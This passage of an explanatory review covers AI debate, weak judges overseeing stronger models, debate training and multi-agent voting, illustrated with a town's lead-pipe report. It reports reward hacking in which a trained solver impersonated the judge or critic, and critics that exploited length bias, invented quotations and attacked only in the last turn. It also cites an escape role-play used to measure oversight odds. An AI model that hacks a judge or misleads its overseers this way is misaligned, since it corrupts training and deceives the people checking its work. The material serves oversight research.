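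Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. People who discussed the question with two AI models arguing opposite sides improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A committee that discusses a debate may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate, and would do better to have its members write down their votes before the discussion.

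### AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had AI models from 2024 and 2025 judge the debates. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
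| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are too large to be due to chance. The small open models were also strongly influenced by the order of the arguments, and a debate can't help a judge that mostly prefers whichever argument it reads first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42% when it came second.

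To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a particular view. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further toward its assigned view. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that view was right and fell from 13% to 8% when it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the wrong view rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it met strong arguments. A model that sticks to the wrong answer may just be following the first instruction.

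In panels of AI judges, agreement can spread without improving accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The drop came from panels in which most judges held the right view. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 82% because a wrong minority sometimes won the others over or prevented a consensus, and the researchers counted failure to agree as a wrong answer.

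Outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% compared with 18% when no consensus was required), although this gap could be due to chance. Increasing these panels from three judges to seven didn't help.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when seven judges came from several different models and had different personas, but slightly lowered it in panels of identical copies. This fits the earlier arithmetic on shared errors. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so either could explain the difference.

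### Debate compared with taking the model's word

Across the experiments with human judges, debate helps most when the debaters can quote a text that contains the answer.

| Study | Judges | Topic | Text hidden from judges? | Baseline | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | Long texts | Judges hadn't read all of it | No arguments | No gain |
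| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Long texts | Judges hadn't read all of it | No arguments | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Mostly student debaters | Science fiction | Yes | Consultancy, 74% | 84% (+10 points) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Mostly student debaters | Science fiction | Yes | Consultancy, 80% | 78% (no clear difference) |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained judges | Science fiction | Yes | Question only, 60%; consultancy, 78% | 88% (+28 and +10) |
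| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with known beliefs, 51 of them for debate | COVID-19 | Judges couldn't open the debaters' sources | Own first answer, 63%; consultancy, 60% | 70% (+7 and +10) |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 non-experts for debate, 80 for consultancy | Science and technology | No | Own first answer, 41%; consultancy, 49% | 58% (+16 and +9) |

A reader would normally ask an AI system and believe the answer, but none of these baselines matches that. A method can beat consultancy and still do much worse than believing the AI's answer.

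Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much worse, if we assume that judges would have behaved the same way with a more reliable adviser. Across all their consultancy sessions, judges ended up with the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when the adviser was wrong.

| How often the adviser is right | Accuracy if the reader always believes it | Accuracy if the reader questions it as these judges did | Accuracy with debate |
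|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

When the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time, debate is the worst of the three. Judges might question a reliable adviser less, which would bring the figures in the middle column closer to those for simply believing the adviser, but debate would still come last.

People in these studies would often have done better by accepting an AI model's answer than by judging a debate. On Carro and colleagues' questions, five of the AI judges scored between 85% and 93% before reading any debate, far higher than people scored after reading one. Khan and colleagues found that an AI model with access to the stories answered 92.5% of questions correctly, compared with 88% for people judging debates.

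Supporters of debate can fairly reply that researchers designed it for systems nobody should simply believe. If a system were trying to mislead its readers, believing it could be disastrous, and a method that still got them to 70% or 88% accuracy would be valuable. Researchers also need questions with known answers, which models tend to answer well, but nobody knows how often a model is right about a question like whether a particular town can wait ten years to replace its pipes.

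But the council still has to decide what to do if a debate goes against the report. Suppose the system is right on 85% of such questions, a debate persuades the council member that it is wrong this time, and the debate's errors are unrelated to the system's. If she is as accurate as Carro and colleagues' main debate group, the original answer still has an 81% chance of being right. If she is as accurate as Rahman and colleagues' judges, the chance is 71%, so in both cases she should stay with the report. The chance falls below half, to 44%, only if she is as accurate as Khan and colleagues' judges, who had genuine quotes from a text that contained the answer.

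A more direct test would show people the answer a model prefers, let them read a debate about it, and count how often they reject it when it is wrong and when it is right. Recchia and colleagues studied a closely related problem and found it hard to help people who can already see the output of an AI system that is usually but not always correct. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had earlier let the adviser choose its own answer, but they used AI models as judges.

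## Experiments with weaker AI models as judges

Researchers often test debate with weaker AI models instead of people as judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also measured how often judges reject a system's own answer, both when it is wrong and when it is right.

AI judges are cheap and fast. Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine sets and called AI models about five million times. One person would need about 211 hours to judge each of those questions once in one format, at the rate of about 11 minutes per session that Rahman and colleagues' participants needed. Researchers can also make the judge stronger or weaker by swapping in another model. Because the questions have known answers, a program can mark every verdict.

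These experiments assume that a weak model makes much the same mistakes as a person who is out of their depth, which is doubtful. A model judge may share the debaters' mistakes, and although it doesn't get tired or have a stake in the outcome, it may favour whichever argument comes first or is longest. Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow and judge the arguments of AI systems far more capable than themselves.

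### Little gain when nothing is hidden

In the 2024 experiments, copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each other, and four models judged, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. On these questions, every judge except Gemma was more accurate with a debate than with neither the article nor a debate, much as debate had helped people. But the judges were more accurate when they read the article themselves than when they relied on a debate.

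On the other questions, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, nothing was hidden from the judge, and debate helped little or not at all compared with the judge answering alone. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 improved somewhat, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and both Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after reading a debate. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no measurable difference. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline.

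They then looked only at cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, was arguing for the answer it would have chosen on its own. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges that heard a single adviser were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. After a debate, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more of the right ones.

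When a system is right this often, debate improves a judge's overall accuracy only if the judge catches more than five extra percentage points of the wrong answers for each percentage point of right answers lost. In the experiment, these two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, and the weaker judges were less accurate with a debate than with a single adviser.

Accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, though. If waiting ten years to replace the pipes could harm children and replacing them early would only waste money, the council might accept several false alarms to catch one bad recommendation. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that, during training, a judge who approves whatever answer the model gives will reinforce the model's mistakes.

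### When a critic helps the judge

More recent experiments let both AI systems choose which position to argue. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer without a critic. Since the critic is free to agree, this form of debate is closer to getting a second opinion than to the game Irving and colleagues described.

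The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of colours into another. The judge saw everything the debaters saw.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure that penalises a judge for approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "right" and one for "wrong". Each F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of solutions given that verdict that deserved it, and *R* is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that got it.

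For example, suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because its F1 score for the verdict "wrong" is zero. A judge that approves 50 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 70% and a macro-F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is 10 points higher and macro-F1 almost 30 points higher, so macro-F1 can make an improvement look larger than it is.

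The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which a review of the transcripts found that the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by proposer alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
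| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | None | 67%, 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the gains for the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points. After a commenter objected online that macro-F1 might favour debate, the researchers calculated the gains in plain accuracy, which were 8 to 11 points.

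Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This tradeoff between the two kinds of error was much better than in the 2024 experiments.

Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairings met two conditions. The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the solution. The judge also treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements without testing them.

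In all five pairings, the critic was better at solving the problems, and it was also better at checking solutions than at producing them, so neither advantage is enough to predict success.

Five pairings are too few to make the two conditions more than a plausible hypothesis. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the two failures, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which might be a simpler explanation for the result.

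It is also unclear how much the judge contributed. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's own, so accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The researchers later reported that the larger Qwen judge did far worse on solutions the critic had misjudged. Those problems were probably harder too, but the researchers suspected that judges were mostly accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them.

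Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges read the whole debate or only the critic's opening statement. If this also holds for policy reports, the council could skip the debate and ask a second system for one critique. But it would need to know that the critic is better than the council at judging such reports. Measuring that would require earlier reports whose recommendations are known to have been right or wrong.

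### As the gap in skill widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system pulls further ahead. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and gave each a rating like those of chess players. If the overseer's rating in the game is *G* and the other system's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

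1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins one game in 11. The researchers took ratings of the models' general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They measured how a model's skill in each game depends on its general ability, because a 400-point lead in general ability can mean a larger or smaller lead in a particular game.

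They also allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding stages narrows the gap in strength at each stage, but every stage has to succeed. For each game, the researchers calculated the number of stages that gives the best overall chance of success.

With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success rates of:

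- 51.7% for debate, where the judge has to pick the true side
- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer among them
- 10.0% for finding a flaw that another model has deliberately hidden in a computer program
- 9.4% for a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a company

A judge who tosses a coin picks the true side of a debate half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's 51.7% success rate makes it seem further ahead than it is. A judge would reach that rate by knowing the answer in 3.4% of debates and guessing in the rest, which gives 17 more correct verdicts per thousand debates than coin tosses would.

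The trend within the debates is more encouraging, because on three of the four question sets stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. On the fourth, neither skill changed much with model strength. Engels and colleagues conclude that a model specialised in oversight might stay effective even against very persuasive debaters.

These are rough estimates. Each set had only 20 questions, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The strongest model was only 274 points above the weakest, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond any gap the researchers tested.

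### Training a model against a judge

In all the experiments so far in this section, the debaters were models that had already been trained. Debate was designed for use during training, which puts much more strain on the judge.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one AI model scores the answers of another, which learns to produce answers that score well. Companies want this for work that no program can grade and that people would take too long to read. Here the weak judge represents an actual AI judge rather than a person, since a company might well use its previous model to train the next one.

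The danger is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, as when a cleaning robot sweeps the mess under the rug. When a judge gives the score, reward hacking is the same as judge hacking.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained models to debate questions about texts the judges couldn't see, and compared using one adviser with using two. The judges became more accurate. But the experiment assigned the debaters their answers, so it couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

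Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

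The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell as training went on |
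| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the ground truth. The gain was only two percentage points, based on four runs with debate and three without. Julian Michael had said the field lacked evidence that better supervision during training produces a more accurate model, and this result supplies some.

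With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. Researchers need an answer key to see this and stop the training in time, because otherwise they would see only the rising reward and might take it for progress.

The judge's performance explains the difference. Kenton and colleagues measured how closely its verdicts matched the truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The match got steadily worse without Bob but lasted much longer with him.

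The transcripts show that, without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, use an authoritative tone, and sometimes declare the problem flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions impersonated the judge or Bob in this way. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice still took shortcuts but didn't develop the same tricks.

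The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice exploited this judge faster, and a critique from Bob helped less than before. Letting Alice reply to the critique brought her accuracy almost back to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. So a rebuttal can be useful in training, at least if the judge is too weak to solve the problems, even though Elasky and colleagues found that it didn't change verdicts.

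In one alternative to debate, which resembles factored cognition, Alice had to lay out her solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. They didn't study this run in detail, but it suggests that splitting an argument into short steps doesn't necessarily make it easier to check.

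### Critics that learn to fool the judge

In early runs with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post about the experiment that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words stopped this.

Even then, Alice's opponent used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. It invented quotations when the judge was weakened. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it stopped doing so as training went on because it received no reward when Alice won.

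Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly accept this. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can regardless of the facts, because the company will keep only Alice's first answer. They still worry that the word limit may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

Bob is also a concern because someone checking the pipe report would read the critique, and a critic trained this way is a poor guide. Training against Bob might have made the system that wrote the report more accurate, but the council would do better not to ask Bob for advice.

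Another team got a more troubling result earlier in 2026, when it trained a model to solve easier mathematics problems and criticise the solutions before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version with four turns, the critic first said that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver still became more accurate, probably because the judge was still most likely to accept a correct solution.

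Kenton and colleagues think the main difference is that the other team's model had nearly mastered its problems before training began. That team had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave it something to learn. A model that can't improve much at mathematics can still become more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and harder problems in their own experiment.

The word limit may matter just as much. The other team's critics could write several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of failure without a limit. If so, the results of both experiments largely support the same conclusion, that critics trained in this way will exploit the judge unless something stops them. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

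In a third experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic needs training at all. It used a cheaper substitute called best-of-*N*, in which a model writes many answers and the judge chooses which one to keep. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 problems.

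On programming problems, picking the solution the judge liked best lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a critic reversed the drop, and a rebuttal helped further. On proofs written for a computer to check, a critic helped but a rebuttal did harm, and giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate. On grid puzzles like those in Elasky and colleagues' study, picking the judge's favourite raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

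Choosing the critiques that were most persuasive against the solver made no measurable difference on any of the three compared with using an ordinary critic. This fits poorly with the theory that debate works because each side pushes the other to improve.

Kenton and colleagues had found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that didn't learn along with Alice gave no improvement over the judge alone. The most likely explanation is that choosing the best of ten or twenty answers applies mild pressure, while a long training run gives the solver time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests something similar, and adds that the problems it used may have been too easy for a better critic to matter.

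One of its examples also shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The solver had proposed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. The critic tested it on three points in a row, starting in the middle. The formula gives 6 steps, and the critic said the right answer was 4. The judge was completely convinced that the formula was wrong, which it was, but the critic's answer was also wrong. The right answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes 4 more on average.

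This would count as a success in training because the judge rejected a wrong solution, but the critique would have misled a council member who relied on it for the correct figure.

Researchers have also begun to test the more elaborate debate rules that theorists designed to counter obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play a prover-estimator game about long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory as closely as they could, but found that the incentives still went wrong.

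### From mathematics to open-ended analyses

Researchers can detect reward hacking in mathematics and code because they can check the answers. Kenton and colleagues could tell that Alice was getting worse only because they knew the true answers. In a trial on policy reports, the judge's approval would rise in the same way, but nobody could tell whether the reports were getting better or just more convincing.

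These subjects also favour an honest critic. A single failing input proves that a program is wrong, and even a fairly weak judge can often confirm the failure. In Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, better critics helped only when they could compute such an input. Few objections to the pipe report can be settled this way. If a critic says that the towns in a cited study had less acidic water, the council can check the acidity, but it has to judge whether the difference undermines the recommendation. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise plausible but unsound arguments on questions like that.

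Mathematics may be a harder test than the council's task in one respect. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. Because faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer, a judge who found a mistake still had to work out the answer. But if a critic shows that the case for waiting ten years depends on a misread table, the council can send the report back without knowing how long a wait would be safe.

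Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could be especially useful on open-ended work because the evidence against an analysis is often scattered or left unstated. A critic might point out a hidden assumption about causes or two sections that contradict each other, and a judge could then check that problem without redoing the whole analysis. They did not test this hypothesis.

Explaining why an assumption is wrong may also take more than 150 words. A critic can point out an algebra mistake within that limit, but probably can't describe two towns where the water treatment failed, explain why they resemble this one, and answer the obvious reply. A longer limit would give an honest critic room to make that case, but it would also give a dishonest critic more room to exploit the judge.

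Some tasks have no answer key to measure a judge against. Li and colleagues give the example of asking an AI system to analyse data, with instructions that might be little more than some sources and a broad question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a stronger AI model in place of the key while training smaller ones. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge's answers closer to the stronger model's. But if the stronger model also answered that the water treatment works everywhere, the experiment would count a shared mistake as a success.

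## Benchmark studies of AI models that discuss and vote

A council that doubts an AI report on its lead pipes could ask several models and see whether they agree. Multi-agent discussion automates this comparison and also lets the models revise their answers before they vote.

A model in a discussion isn't rewarded for finding faults, as a debater before a judge is, and the procedure encourages the models to agree. The user usually sees only the winning answer, so they can't tell whether the models corrected a mistake or just went along with each other.

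### The first experiments

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later studies copy. Suppose three models are asked how many guests would make two party venues cost the same, when one charges $200 plus $5 a guest for food and the other charges $25 a guest with food included. Two models answer 10, while the third leaves out the food charge and answers 8. In the next round, each model receives the other two solutions with an instruction to treat them as advice and give an updated answer. The third model adds the missing $5 a guest and changes its answer to 10. After a fixed number of rounds, a program takes the most common answer.

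In this example, a vote would have given 10 without any discussion. Discussion changes the result only when it changes the majority, for instance when one model has the right answer and the other two switch to it.

Du and colleagues found that discussion among three copies of ChatGPT raised accuracy on school mathematics from 77% to 85%. A vote among three separate answers reached 81%, so voting alone produced half of the gain, and the other half could be due to chance. The discussion also generated at least twice as many answers as the vote. Du and colleagues acknowledged that the models sometimes settled confidently on a wrong answer.

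In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) told one model to disagree with another, while a third decided when to end the debate and which answer to give. On 200 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26% to 37%, compared with 29.5% for voting. GPT-4 got 51% on its own.

### Giving a single model the same budget

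*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) compared five discussion methods with a single model answering alone. It tested four models from 2024 on nine sets of questions covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each discussion used about six model calls. The simplest single-model method used one call, with an instruction to reason step by step. None of the five discussion methods beat it in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

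The early gains were real, but they were measured against a weak baseline. With GPT-4o-mini, discussion still beat a single model that wasn't told to reason step by step in 34 of 45 comparisons. The test was also slightly unfair to discussion, because two of the five discussion methods didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning and improved when Zhang and colleagues added it. Self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used, usually scored highest where the researchers could apply it.

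Newer tests with small models had similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026) tested 23 small models. Three models discussing for three rounds beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three of the four tasks, but did no better than a vote among nine separate answers. The discussion also processed 3.4 times as much text, because every model reread the others' solutions each round. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), discussion did slightly better than voting on average, but most of its wins and losses cancelled out.

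Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of discussion and voting most directly in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and counted the votes with and without discussion.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies discuss for two rounds, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
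| Five copies discuss for five rounds, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Five copies vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, voting leads only because of simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the two-round discussion scored 76%. The two are level on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, voting leads by 2.5 points even when arithmetic is excluded.

### Why discussion may add nothing

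Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation that works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a model's belief is an urn of ten balls, six marked with the right answer, and the model answers by drawing one at random. It then reads five answers from copies of itself and adds a matching ball to the urn for each. On average three of the five are right, so the urn now holds nine right balls out of 15, and the chance of drawing the right answer is still 60%.

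In general, if a share *p* of *A* balls is right and the model reads *n* answers, the expected new share is (*pA* + *pn*)/(*A* + *n*) = *p*. This makes the share a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. A particular discussion can make a model more or less accurate, but on average each model ends up as accurate as it began. A vote does help, because when each of five independent answers is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

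The crucial assumption is that every answer adds one ball, however good or bad its reasoning. An AI model that gave more weight to sound arguments would gain from discussion. The assumption looks about right for the small models in the study, since the copies' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. A larger Qwen model gave similar results.

Models reach right answers during discussion but also abandon some of them. When the researchers used the answer key to freeze each right answer as soon as it appeared, Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83%, but this method can't be used on new questions, which have no answer key. Freezing answers that matched the majority instead gave about 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

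### Giving up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed strong and weak models to see which ones persuade the others. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest of their three models and Mistral-7B the weakest. The models voted before the discussion and again after two rounds.

| Team | General knowledge: before, after | School mathematics: before, after |
|---|---|---|
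| Three GPT-4o-mini | 81.4%, 82.2% | 94.0%, 94.4% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0%, 68.0% | 88.4%, 92.8% |
| One of each model | 57.8%, 63.4% | 86.8%, 90.2% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral-7B | 82.8%, 80.8% | 93.4%, 93.0% |
| Two Llama-3.1-8B, one Mistral-7B | 51.8%, 43.6% | 82.6%, 75.8% |
| One Llama-3.1-8B, two Mistral-7B | 40.0%, 28.0% | 61.0%, 64.8% |

On a third set, about common sense, discussion lowered accuracy for all ten teams tested. Across the three sets, discussion made the vote less accurate in 21 of 30 cases, though many of the changes were small.

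Models switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This is partly because many answers were right to begin with, at least in the stronger teams. But a model was most likely to give up a right answer when no other model shared it, which looks like conformity. The AI panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong.

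Zhang and colleagues give an example in which three copies of a model had to say what a person having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". Reading one another's answers persuaded the first two to switch to "laughter" and the third to switch to "pleasure", so the majority answer changed to "laughter".

Larger groups have this problem too. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a small model adopted the most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases. The final vote also discarded many correct answers that some copy had produced. Having each copy recheck its own work alone gave better accuracy for the compute used. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models confidently agree on false claims, and that the pattern of who talks to whom has little effect on a group's conclusion.

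These discussion tests all used small models or models from 2024. Current models may be better at recognising a sound argument and sticking with it. Voting has a separate weakness that also affects stronger models.

### Three models and a vote

Suppose three models each answer 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right on about 51 questions, exactly two on 38, only one on 10, and none on 1. A majority vote is therefore right on about 90, ten more than any model alone.

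Now suppose some questions are traps that all three models get wrong. Each model still gets 80 right, and its other errors are independent.

| Share of each model's errors that are traps | Majority right | Votes that are unanimous | Unanimous votes that are right | 2–1 votes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 52% | 98% | 80% |
| A quarter | 89% | 62% | 91% | 84% |
| Half | 87% | 73% | 86% | 89% |
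| All | 80% | 100% | 80% | No such votes |

As models share more of their errors, the overall accuracy of their vote falls slowly, but a unanimous vote becomes weaker evidence much faster. If errors are independent, a unanimous answer is almost certainly right. If half of the errors come from traps, questions that lead every model to the same wrong answer, unanimity is slightly weaker evidence than a split vote, because a split shows that the question wasn't a trap. Real errors don't divide so neatly into these two kinds, and unanimity is usually some evidence that an answer is right.

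Voting can also lower accuracy when the models differ in skill. If one model is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 89% of the time, even if their errors are independent. A reader who can tell which model is best would do better to use it alone.

### How similar the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, which suggests that errors may become more similar as models improve.

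*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key couldn't tell which one.

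Mistakes in answer keys probably explain some of this agreement. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. On one of those 160, all 37 gave the same answer, so either they all made the same mistake or the key was wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* models' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

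*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent voters. Nine models from seven companies had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Three models with that correlation would be worth 1.7. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the total above 2.6. Even a much weaker correlation sets a low limit, as *Odds Law* (2026) shows with a correlation of 0.1, at which a thousand voters are worth about ten.

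All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent voters of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimous answers were still much more likely to be right than the panel's answers overall, which were right 72% of the time. The task may overstate the problem of shared errors on factual questions, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and many items were open to interpretation.

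Sometimes every model is wrong, and then no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 leading models and found that they almost never all failed on a multiple-choice question, where some model can always guess right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same graduate-level science questions, there were some that all 67 got wrong. Across the study's open-ended tasks, such failures were 2.5 to 8 times as common as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. A recommendation about lead pipes is closer to these tasks than to a multiple-choice exam.

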